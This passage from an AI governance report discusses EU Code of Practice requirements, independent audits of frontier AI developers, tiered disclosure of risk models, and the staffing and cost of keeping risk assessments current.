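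| Publishes it | The NRC wants the methods and data behind a plant's changes open to public review | The company, which usually decides how much detail to give |

Under the Code, companies must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of adopting it. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code also requires tests by independent evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

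Experts strongly support outside audits. In the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 62 to 87 per cent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce the risk, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but only because Anthropic allowed it. An auditor that depends on a company's permission may worry that the company won't allow another review after a harsh one. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to companies at random, and the workshop's participants thought no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Some participants wanted developers, who know their systems best, to build the first version of each risk model, and outsiders to challenge it using their own information.

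Companies may also keep quiet about a danger they can't yet fix, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. The participants suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith. They also wanted a neutral body to collect reports. NASA does this for aviation because companies hesitated to share information directly with their regulator. The participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to combine the results of different risk models. But they noted that governments have pressed the panel towards cautious conclusions, and they expected AI companies and governments to put the same pressure on an AI body.

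### What to disclose, and to whom

The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure because a detailed risk model of a biological attack could help someone carry one out. For example, the public might see the total risk estimate, its range and the main assumptions. Vetted researchers would also see how the steps of the attack fit together, and a few government specialists would see the full scenario and the probability of each step. Participants thought the structure of a risk model was often both more useful to outsiders and less sensitive than its exact values.

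The disadvantage is that fewer people can find mistakes. SaferAI published the inputs to its ransomware baseline, so any reader can question its figure for the average ransom, whereas strict tiers would limit that to a few approved readers. There was little reason to hide those inputs, since most came from public reports of past crimes, but the case for secrecy is much stronger for biological weapons.

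### Keeping assessments current

If five companies each released four important models a year, and each model needed fresh estimates for nine scenarios, they would need 180 expert panels a year. At the price of SaferAI's ransomware panel, these would cost only $1.8 million in total, but with nine experts on each, there would be 1,620 places to fill. The ransomware panel also took eight weeks, a long wait for a company that releases a model every three months.

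Analysts could save much of this effort by revising only the assumptions that a new model affects. The Code allows companies to reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. It also requires them to review their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

Regulators also need enough staff to oversee the models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules. They warned that the Act's cut-off, based on the computing power used in training, might cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, but even a unit of that size would have several models per person if it had to oversee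 hundreds.
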